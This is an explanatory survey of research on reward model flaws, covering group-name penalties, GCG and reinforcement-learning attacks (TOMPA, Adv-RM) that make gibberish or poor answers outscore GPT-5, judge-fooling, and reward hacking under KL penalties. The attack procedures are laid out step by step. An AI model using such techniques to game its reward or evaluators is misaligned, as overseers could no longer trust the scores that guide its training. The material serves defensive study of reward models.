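Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used better human data to test seven other open reward models. The data came mainly from 493 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every answer choice for each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function and measured how close they were to the percentages of people who chose each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

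How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on which model was used. On a second dataset, in which people from many backgrounds talked with chatbots and gave feedback, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Part of that range may come from the scale of the scores, because softmax puts nearly all the probability on one answer when scores are far apart and splits it almost evenly when they are close. However, the models largely agreed about which groups they matched best. On the survey data, their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Switching reward models might therefore change how well a policy reflects public opinion overall but leave the same groups better represented than others.

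### Low scores for the names of groups

Some of the most worrying low scores went to ordinary names for groups of people. In the Llama-based model from Ray2333, "homosexuals" scored second-lowest among about 128,000 possible answers to the "greatest" question. In the Gemma-based model from the same developer, "Jews" had the lowest combined score for "best" and "worst" among tokens in both vocabularies. A natural interpretation is that the models rate these groups as bad.

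Scores on the "worst" prompt suggest a different explanation. If a reward model treated a group as a bad thing, the group's name should score well as an answer to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", but these names scored low on both questions. "Africans", "Asians", "Hispanics", "Palestinians", "Germans" and "Whites" were also near the bottom of the Gemma-based model's combined ranking. The model seems to penalise answers that name any such group, whether the question is positive or negative.

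Other low scores fit the same pattern. One Llama-based model put both "Democrats" and "Republicans" near the bottom for the "greatest" prompt, and another put "Syria", "Venezuela" and "Crimea" there. These words often come up in heated conversations. Christian and colleagues think that names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data, and that reward models therefore learn to penalise the names themselves. They compare this with hate-speech detectors, some of which have flagged harmless sentences for containing a word such as "Muslim". The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against the training data, which they describe as poorly documented.

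Whether this penalty is a quirk depends on the prompt. A low score is right when the question asks for the worst thing ever, because almost nobody wants a chatbot to answer with the name of a people. A low score is also easier to defend than it looks when the question asks for the greatest thing, since many people would find that answer odd too. The penalty would do more harm in longer responses if, for example, it led a policy to avoid naming the people involved when explaining the history of civil rights. Christian and colleagues call this risk "linguistic erasure", but one-word answers can't show whether it happens.

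Researchers can test longer responses by changing only the identity stated in them. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes adding a statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the beginning of the same response and checking whether the reward model's preferences change. Demir and colleagues report that such statements change the preferences.

Demir and colleagues instead changed the identity in the prompt. They found that a newer Skywork reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person, and that this bonus was larger for responses the policy had written for such prompts. A bonus that was equal for every response to a prompt would do no harm in training, but an unequal one can make the reward model favour different answers for different people, and a policy can learn to give them.

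### Longer responses: greedy coordinate gradient search

For responses of more than one token, Christian and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that other researchers had introduced in 2023 to find jailbreak suffixes. It improves a response one token at a time. Applied to a reward model, with the prompt held fixed, it works like this:

1. Start with any response of the desired length, such as a row of x's.
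2. Use the network's gradient to estimate how the score would change if each token were swapped for each other token in the vocabulary.
3. Draw a set of candidate responses from the most promising swaps, each differing from the current response in one token.
4. Run the reward model on every candidate to get its actual score, and keep the best one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

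A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and it is not obvious how to make a small change to a token. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the usual solution. The network looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm can treat the entries of this vector as continuous quantities and calculate the gradient with respect to each of them. If $g_{i,b}$ is the gradient for token $b$ at position $i$, the estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is

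$$r(x, y_{i:a \to b}) - r(x,y) \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}.$$

A response of 20 Gemma tokens has about five million possible single-token swaps. Testing them all would take about five million runs of the reward model, but one backward pass estimates how each swap would change the score. The algorithm then needs to test only a small sample.

The estimate is rough because replacing one token with another is a large change, and the gradient gives only the slope at the starting point. Cardoso and colleagues measured how rough it is in a related task, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps that improved the result, those with the best gradient estimates were hardly more common than those with much worse ones, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

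The search also depended on where it started and on chance. Runs from the same starting text often reached very different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. When Cardoso and colleagues combined the gradient method with a search that builds up text from likely next tokens, they found stronger activations than GCG for 70% of the features, so GCG usually fell short of the maximum. They were maximizing an internal feature rather than a reward, but GCG takes the same approximate steps in both cases.

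Christian and colleagues ran GCG on the Gemma-based model from Ray2333, the smallest of the ten models they studied. They changed the loss to the squared error between the model's score and a target value, and modified the algorithm to stop it from looping when the response had only a few tokens. The table shows the most extreme scores they reported for each prompt. The first row comes from the exhaustive search.

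| Prompt | Length of response | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" | One token | just over 4.5 | −9.6 |
| "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" | Two or three tokens | 9.4 | −12.6 |
| "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" | Two or three tokens | 8.3 | −12.4 |
| "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" | Two or three tokens | 4.6 | −12.5 |
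| "What is the best thing ever?" | Longer | 9.7 | −17.0 |
| "What is the worst thing ever?" | Longer | 7.7 | −16.0 |

The highest-scoring short response to the "greatest" question was "LIFE" with a full stop and two asterisks (chatbots use asterisks to mark bold text). It scored almost five points more than any single token, which implies odds of more than 100 to 1 that a person would prefer it to "LOVE". People surely do not care that much about a full stop and two asterisks. Other high-scoring short responses contained emoji.

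The longer responses with the highest scores looked like pieces of a friendly reply out of order. The one that scored 9.7 praised authentic love and ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another began as a grammatical statement that there is no objectively best thing. The search turned it into an ungrammatical string that still called the question subjective, added congratulations, and scored 9.3. For the "worst" question, the highest-scoring responses also said that the question was debatable. The lowest-scoring responses to both questions consisted mainly of code fragments and control tokens. One search for a low-scoring response started from a list of the single words the model scored highest and still reached −16.3.

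Christian and colleagues found that the highest-scoring responses to "worst" scored lower than those to "best", and suggested that the model gives negative content lower scores even when the question asks for it. That comparison is weak evidence because scores for different prompts don't share a common scale, but the gap between the highest and lowest responses to the same prompt doesn't depend on one. For the short responses, the gap was 17 points for "worst", compared with 21 for "best" and 22 for "greatest". The smaller gap for "worst" fits their suggestion, provided that the searches came about equally close to the true extremes for each prompt.

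### What each search can establish

For a given reward model and prompt, exhaustive search guarantees that no token scores higher than the one it ranks first. It also ranks every other token, so researchers can measure skew, compare models, and confirm that a particular word does not score well, which they could not do with only a few extreme examples. Christian and colleagues (2026) also note that exhaustive search involves no random sampling, so its results do not depend on sampling choices.

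However, the guarantee applies only to responses of one length. Some responses of two or three tokens scored almost five points higher than the best single token, so the best one-token response is not the one the reward model scores highest overall, and it may not resemble that response.

GCG can search longer responses but can't show that it has found the highest-scoring one. It stops at a local optimum, a response that none of the swaps it tried could improve, and a higher-scoring response may be several swaps away. The score it reaches is therefore a lower bound on the highest possible score. For example, the search shows that the highest possible score for a response to "What is the best thing ever?" is at least 9.7. If the response it found is bad, that is enough to show that the reward model makes a mistake. However, kinds of text that the search didn't find may also score highly.

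GCG also does not limit how improbable the text can be, and Cardoso and colleagues report that it usually produces gibberish. A policy that must stay close to its reference model would be unlikely to write most of these responses.

In 2026, Christian and colleagues noted that the longer responses showed the same qualitative patterns as the single tokens, and called this preliminary evidence that the one-token results generalise. Some patterns carried over. Code scored badly, answers that called the question subjective scored well, and "Jews" appeared in low-scoring responses to both "greatest" and "worst". But the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring single tokens were mostly words for harm, while its lowest-scoring longer responses were mostly code. They tried GCG on only one of the ten models, so it is unclear whether models that disagreed about single tokens would disagree in the same way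 about longer text.

Another limit is the narrow range of prompts. The 2025 study used three versions of one question for its exhaustive search. The 2026 follow-up used 54 prompts and got consistent results, although it scored a chosen list of words instead of the whole vocabulary. All 54 were rewordings of the same two questions. The 27 positive ones combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good") with three endings such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a single word. The results hold across these rewordings but may well depend on the subject. People rarely ask chatbots for one-word verdicts on everything that exists, and these experiments do not show how the same reward models rank answers about medicine, law or code.

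## Bad answers that score above good ones

Reinforcement learning searches have found text that is much worse than GCG's jumbled but friendly replies and still outscores good answers. They train a language model, the attack policy, to write responses that a chosen reward model overrates. Unlike GCG, they need only the reward model's scores, not its gradients.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The obvious attack is to train a chatbot to raise the score and see what it writes. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the chatbot has produced. A chatbot produces fluent text, so this search would rarely try anything else. Zhang and colleagues get around the problem with TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which scrambles each response before the reward model scores it. One round of training works like this:

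1. The attack policy, which starts as an ordinary chatbot, writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A fixed rule swaps the tokens in each response for other tokens. The rule is the same for every prompt and does not change during training.
3. The reward model scores the swapped text as a response to the original prompt.
4. The learning algorithm makes a response more likely if its swapped version scored above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scored below.

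At first the policy writes normal sentences, which the swap turns into low-scoring gibberish. Over many rounds, the policy learns which tokens the swap turns into high-scoring gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tried two rules for swapping tokens. The first used the fact that language models store tokens as numbers, which different developers assign differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote the responses, and the reward model's Llama tokenizer treated Qwen's token numbers as its own. Numbers too large for Llama's vocabulary all became its last token. For the second rule, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, and a random shuffle of the vocabulary determined the replacement for every token except the control tokens.

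The training prompts were 10,000 real user requests from the WildChat collection. Each trained policy then wrote eight outputs for each of 100 new prompts covering factual questions, creative writing and matters of opinion. An output succeeded if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The main target, a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the attack on a similar Skywork model based on Qwen3, with the roles of Llama and Qwen reversed.

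| Responses | Llama-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other model's token numbers | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

These averages reflect consistently high scores rather than a few lucky outputs. With the shuffled vocabulary, the lowest of the eight scores for each prompt on the Llama-based model averaged 42.78, and the highest averaged 44.54. The attack was a little less reliable on the Qwen-based model, where all eight outputs scored below GPT-5's answer on six of the 100 prompts.

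One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack on the Llama-based model produced names from programming libraries mixed with scraps of several languages. This text scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. The Qwen-based model also scored gibberish above GPT-5's story, but only by 15.56 to 14.38. The success rate counts both cases equally, so interpreting it also requires the size of the gap.

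The random-token row tests whether the reward models give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Each response was a string of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On the Llama-based model, these responses averaged about −3, and none beat GPT-5. The shuffled text that the attack policy produced before training averaged −18.15, while the gibberish that the attack eventually found averaged about 44. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not earn a high score, and the search had to find particular patterns that do.

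It is less clear what those patterns are. In the published example of the attack that used Qwen's token numbers on the Llama-based model, one reserved control token appears repeatedly. It is probably the last token in Llama's vocabulary, which replaced every number that was out of range. A developer could easily filter out such tokens, but that would not stop the shuffled-vocabulary attack on the same model, because the published example of that attack consists of ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that shortening the gibberish removed most of its score, so length also matters.

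### Readable answers that another reward model doubts

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, present an attack called Adv-RM that leaves the text unscrambled. Its attack policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and writes directly for the reward model. A high score is then no longer proof of an error, because the policy could have earned it by writing a good answer. To steer the search towards errors, Adv-RM brings in a second reward model. If $r_1$ is the score from the target and $r_2$ the score from the second model, the attack policy's reward is

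$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21, while one that scores 3 and −1 earns 13. The search therefore mainly favors text that the second model scores very low, as long as the target scores it above average. TOMPA simply maximizes the score, so the two attacks find different kinds of mistake.

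Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial response above the other response in the pair and a judge preferred the other response. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models also served as judges, and had to prefer the same response in whichever order the pair was shown.

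| Reward model | Success by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Example of what scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

For comparison, they trained policies against each reward model in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. By human judgement, these policies produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. In a similar test with simulated preferences, a policy trained this way mostly wrote good answers with minor oddities such as too much formatting.

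Each model had a different weakness, and attacks on one transferred poorly to the others. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The experiment's design partly explains this. The attack on the 340-billion-parameter model used the 70-billion-parameter one as its second reward model, so it searched for text that the smaller model scored low. The lack of transfer from the smaller model to the larger is stronger evidence of different weaknesses, because that attack used a different second model.

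Transfer helps to distinguish errors that come from patterns in the training data from errors specific to one set of weights. The three models can't settle this because they differ in their base models and training data. The simulated test comes closer because the target and the second model were trained on the same preference pairs and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. For all 128 test prompts, Adv-RM still found a response that the target rated above average and that the simulated human judge, a third reward model, rated far below ordinary responses. At least some errors therefore depend on randomness in a single training run. The result doesn't show what share of errors do, because the search rewards only errors that the second model doesn't make.

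### Training on the bad answers

Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the adversarial responses with better-than-average ordinary responses to the same prompts and labelled the adversarial ones as rejected. They added these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They didn't need people to label the new pairs, because the attack succeeded so often that the adversarial response was almost certainly the worse one. They repeated the attack on the new model, and after two rounds of retraining the attack no longer worked.

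The retrained reward model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for a conventionally trained one, so the extra data did not hurt its accuracy on ordinary text. It helped more in policy training. When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against the retrained model, the policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. In the simulated setting, their best quality was only slightly higher, and the main gain was that quality did not decline afterwards. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

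A reward model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took answers that people had rejected and edited them step by step to make them outscore the preferred answer. Crude edits, such as swapping letters or repeating words, succeeded for 93% of the rejected answers, and replacing words with plausible alternatives succeeded for 99%. The search allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, and Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search budget makes reward models look safer than they are. After they trained a reward model on a mixture of attacks, crude edits succeeded for only 63% of the answers, but plausible substitutions still succeeded for 97%.

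### How to tell that a score is too high

A search for bad answers with high scores needs something other than the reward model to identify the bad answers. The attacks above use a reference answer, disagreement between reward models, or a judge, and each of these can mislead.

Comparing scores with a reference answer is a simple test, and when a response is obviously bad, nobody needs to be asked which of the two is better. If a string of code names outscores a competent story, the reward model has ranked them in the wrong order. A fluent response that outscores GPT-5's, however, may just be better. The reference answer can also have an unusual score. On the Qwen-based model, 1% of random strings outscored GPT-5's answer even though random strings averaged about −8, so at least one of GPT-5's answers probably scored very badly.

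In their version of the test, Tamber and colleagues use a benchmark's preferred answer as the reference and assume that a rejected answer is still bad after hundreds of edits. That assumption is safe when the edits scramble letters, but replacing one plausible word with another could correct the mistake that made people reject the answer, and then the higher score would be right.

Disagreement between reward models can help detect bad answers without a reference answer, even when the text is readable. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulated setting, the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among the responses that Adv-RM had found. Extreme disagreement is therefore a good sign of a bad answer, while the modest disagreement in ordinary text is almost useless as a warning. Even extreme disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, since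 the second model may have underrated a good answer. More seriously, there is no disagreement to find if every reward model overrates a response, which Bukharin and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. This makes the method most likely to miss quirks that come from shared training data, which a developer would most want to know about.

A judge assesses quality directly, but the verdict depends on the judge. In the table above, the attack on the Llama-Nemotron model had a success rate of 83% when judged by people and 24% when judged by Llama 405B. A weaker attack on the Skywork model, which replaced words with synonyms, had a success rate of 56% when judged by DeepSeek-R1, about 20% when judged by people, and 2% when judged by Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool the language-model judges too. People are a better standard here, but with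 50 pairs per method the standard error is about five points, so the difference between 83% and 79% is within sampling error.

Researchers have also searched for ways to fool language-model judges. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write instructions for a chatbot, using a judge's marks out of 10 for the chatbot's answers as the reward. The average mark rose from 7.29 to 7.93 for the smallest chatbot and from 8.06 to 8.22 for Llama 3.1 70B. The method also worked with chatbots and judges not used in training. Checking perplexity did not expose the answers, and human reviewers rarely flagged them. These marks are not as clearly wrong as a high score for gibberish, because better instructions can also produce better answers.

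For readable text, the sensible procedure is to search by disagreement and then have people confirm the results. Gibberish needs less checking but raises a different doubt.

### Would a trained policy ever write such text?

One objection to these results is that the KL penalty keeps a trained policy from ever writing gibberish, so the reward model's score for gibberish doesn't matter in practice.

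Measurements by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, support this. They ran a faster relative of GCG on a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The best response it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses from a Llama chat model. The natural logarithm of its probability under that model was about −1,340. Suppose a policy copies the Llama model 99% of the time and writes this one response the other 1%. The KL divergence is then about

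$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1340) \approx 13.35,$$

and the average reward rises by only $0.01 \times (2.24 - 0.33) \approx 0.02$.

A policy could use the same divergence of 13.35 far better by picking the best of some 1.7 million ordinary responses, since best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference model has a divergence of at most about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The optimal policy would write the strange response as often as all others combined only if the penalty coefficient $\beta$ fell to about 0.0014.

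Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not report how probable TOMPA's gibberish is under a normal chatbot, but it is up to 2,048 tokens long. If each token is again 100,000 times less likely than an ordinary one, then at that length, even with a lead of 26 points, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.001 before the optimal policy wrote the gibberish as often as an ordinary answer of the same length. The objection is therefore probably right about these strings, at least when the penalty has ordinary strength.

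However, a policy doesn't need strings like these to exploit a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

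$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d = a/b$. Best-of-$n$ sampling only ever picks among responses that the reference model has written, so this decline happens without any gibberish. Larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

The same study tested the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from the start, the large model's score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, and caution that the result may depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for policies trained against a language-model judge with 14 billion parameters. The study tried penalty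 weights from 0 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking (high reward without matching quality) at all of them. A stricter penalty also limits improvement, because a policy tied closely to a mediocre reference model can't become much better than that model (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025).

A link between extreme inputs and these ordinary failures has not yet been shown. The best evidence is that correcting a reward model's errors on extreme inputs also helps with the ordinary ones, as in Bukharin and colleagues' retraining. Tamber and colleagues found the same with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained against their more robust reward model stayed closer to the reference model than policies trained against the standard one, and a language-model judge preferred their answers by a small margin, 46.3% to 42.6% with the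 weaker penalty and 46.1% to 39.9% with the stronger one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

Neither study trained on gibberish like TOMPA's, so their evidence covers only milder attacks. Some of the benefit may also come from simply having more varied training data. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, a simpler method that adds responses to unrelated prompts as training examples was a strong competitor, though policies trained with Adv-RM stayed stable for longer.

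### When a penalty on average divergence fails

In theory, rare extreme scores can also make the KL penalty ineffective. KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so a policy can make a rare response much more common while adding little to the divergence, as long as the response stays rare. Whether this increases the average score enough to outweigh the penalty depends on how quickly high scores become rarer under the reference model.

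Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one in a million scores above 100. A policy that raises this chance to 1% gains at least one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the reference policy. The chance of scoring above 1,000 is one in a billion, and raising it to 0.1% also gains at least one point, with a divergence of only about 0.013. As the target score rises, the divergence needed for a one-point gain shrinks towards zero. If the chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same two changes require divergences of 0.94 and 0.99, so a higher target doesn't reduce the divergence.

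Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while giving answers no better than that model's. This happens when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and real quality is not. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

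They then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, using 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. But sampling can miss rare extremes, as the searches described above show. On the Llama-based Skywork model, random strings averaged −3.42 and trained gibberish averaged 43.78. Catastrophic Goodhart also requires high scores to be likely enough under the reference model, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not measure.

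A reward model with light-tailed errors isn't necessarily safe either. Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that such errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of real quality, but Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent, so some features that raise the score also make the answer worse.

One remedy is to penalise large changes in probability more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

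$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Rényi divergence raises the probability ratio to a power, so a few very large ratios can increase it sharply. At order 2, the two moves in the heavy-tailed example have divergences of about 4.6 and 6.9, so aiming for a higher reward now increases the divergence. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence provably limits how far the reward can rise.

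One experiment added either a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty of order 2 or 4 to a variant of TOMPA, each at $\beta = 1$. With the KL penalty, the target reward model's score kept rising, while the score from an outside reward model rose and then fell. With the Rényi penalties, both scores rose and levelled off.

The attack worked despite a KL penalty, but it doesn't directly answer the objection. The penalty applied to the tokens that the attack policy wrote, before the attack turned them into different text for the reward model, so a policy could stay close to its reference model and still send the reward model nothing but gibberish. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty applies to the same text that the reward model scores. The experiment also left the prompt out of the scoring and judged quality only by the outside reward model. It supports Rényi penalties as a way to limit extreme scores, but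 it doesn't show that a normally trained policy would find text that gets such scores.

The objection also applies only to training. As Bukharin and colleagues note, developers also use reward models to choose training data and to moderate a chatbot's responses. Someone who can submit text to such a system faces no penalty for writing text that a language model would never produce.

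## Sudden jumps in reward

TOMPA's gibberish lost most of its score when Zhang and colleagues cut off its end. A reward discontinuity is a large change in reward caused by a small edit to the text. In calculus, a function is discontinuous if its value jumps between points arbitrarily close together. Text has no such points, because the smallest edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Every reward function on text of limited length is therefore continuous in the mathematical sense, as Xu (2025) notes in *The Policy Cliff*. The useful measure for text is the change in score per edited token.

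### Measuring a jump

If $d(y,y')$ is the smallest number of single-token edits that turn response $y$ into response $y'$, a simple measure of steepness is

$$J(y,y') = \frac{|r(x,y') - r(x,y)|}{d(y,y')}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores the answer "17 × 24 = 408" at 6, and changing 408 to 418 lowers the score to 1. If the number is a single token, the ratio of score change to token edits is 5. Now suppose that rewording the correct answer as a full sentence takes ten token edits and lowers the score to 5.8. The ratio is 0.02.

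Reward models use very different scales, so no fixed value separates a sudden jump from a gradual change. A ratio of 0.1 would be tiny for one of the ten models that Christian and colleagues compared and enormous for another. It is better to compare a ratio with others from the same model, or to convert the change in score into a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall of 5 points corresponds to a 99.3% predicted chance that people prefer the original answer.

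*TDRM* (2025) uses a similar ratio for models that score reasoning steps. It divides the change in score between neighbouring steps by the distance between them, then averages over 1,000 sampled solutions. The average shows how smooth a model is overall, but it can hide a single large jump. $J$ has the same problem when an edit covers many tokens, because it is then only the average change per token. It still gives a lower limit on the largest single-token change, since at least one of the single-token steps must change the score by at least that much.

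### The last 256 tokens of a gibberish response

Zhang and colleagues took the gibberish from the attack that used Qwen's token numbers on the Llama-based Skywork model, truncated it at intervals of 256 tokens, and scored each version. The shortest versions had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's 17.48, and above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

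They conclude that the extreme reward appears only when the reward model receives a long enough part of the response. The measurements are too far apart to show how sudden the rise is. The score gained 23 points over 256 tokens, which may have been a steady climb of about 0.09 points per token or a jump at a single token. Averaging over many responses makes a jump harder to see, since each response could jump at a different place. The intervals also count the attack policy's tokens, but the reward model retokenizes the decoded text, so it may have received more or fewer than 256 new tokens.

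It is also unclear whether length is the cause. The reward model computes its score at the end of the input, so every cut also changes the ending that it scores. In training, the attack policy earned reward only for complete responses, so it had no incentive to make the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves. It may have learned an ending that raises the score, in which case the cut would lower the score by removing that ending, not by shortening the response. One could test this by deleting 256 tokens from the middle instead, or by attaching the last 256 tokens to a much shorter text. If the short text then scored about 30, the ending would be responsible.

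A low score for an unfinished response is not necessarily a fault, because developers train reward models on complete responses. For ordinary text, though, the score of a partial response soon predicts the final score well. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared the two for 50 prompts, using a small reward model and responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. Some rise is inevitable as the partial response grows into the full one. By contrast, even the score for seven eighths of a gibberish response gave little indication of the final score.

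The experiment therefore shows that, for this one attack, the last eighth of the text accounts for most of the score, but it doesn't show that there is a sudden jump in reward.

### When a good reward should jump

A large ratio isn't in itself evidence of a mistake. Inserting one word turns "It is safe to take these drugs together" into "It is not safe to take these drugs together", and one of the two answers could kill someone. A reward model that scored them almost equally would be useless for medical questions. A wrong digit in a calculation or a missing bracket in a program can also justify a large change in reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty for their own method, which favours smooth rewards. They note that, in mathematical reasoning, one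 could argue that only a single correct answer in the right format deserves any reward.

A jump is warranted if people, on reflection, would also judge the two versions very differently, and unwarranted otherwise. A reward model can also fail by staying flat when the quality changes, so a model that scored everything the same would get a perfect score on a test that looked only for jumps. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) therefore proposes measuring discriminative ability, which is roughly how well a model separates better responses from worse ones, separately from specificity, which is high when the model gives equally good responses equal scores. Many popular reward models do badly on specificity, and the paper proves that even a seemingly perfect reward model can.

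Its remedy is to group responses into clusters that share one score. It forms the clusters using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network many times with random parts switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is. Policies trained on the grouped scores performed better and did less reward hacking. The grouping removes small, meaningless differences in score but does not make the reward smoother, because the large jumps between clusters remain.

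*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* treats the score after each token of a response as a forecast of the final score. Suppose an answer that names the right capital of Australia ends with a score of 4, one that names the wrong city ends with 0, and the policy gets it right 75% of the time. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the forecast should be 3. It should rise to 4 if the next word is "Canberra" and fall to 0 if it is "Sydney". The filler words before the city's name should hardly move it. The average change is zero, since a gain of 1 three times in four cancels a loss of 3 one time in four. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and it jumps only in response to new information.

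To train a reward model towards this behaviour, the paper adds a penalty on the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. The penalty adjusts only the earlier score, so each score moves towards the average of those that can follow it. It applies equally to every token because preference data do not mark which tokens matter. At a decisive token, the ordinary training loss opposes the penalty, and the developer has to choose the penalty's weight.

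### Edits that should not matter

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines one kind of unwarranted change precisely. Take a pair in which both people and the reward model prefer $y^w$ to $y^l$. Edit the texts so that their substance stays the same and people still prefer the first. The reward model is unstable on this pair if some such edit makes it prefer the second:

$$r(x,y^w) > r(x,y^l) \quad\text{but}\quad r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}^w) < r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}^l),$$

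where the tilde marks the edited version. This definition measures something different from $J$. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.9, a shift of 0.2 is enough to reverse the preference, while a response that leads by 20 points can drop by 10 without any reversal.

To find unstable pairs, the study used the reward model's gradients to pick out the words that most influenced the score, had GPT-4o replace them, and repeated this until the preference flipped. In another test, it added a sentence to each response, describing the better one as possibly harmful or misleading and the worse one as helpful and safe. It reports that reward models frequently reverse their preferences under such edits.

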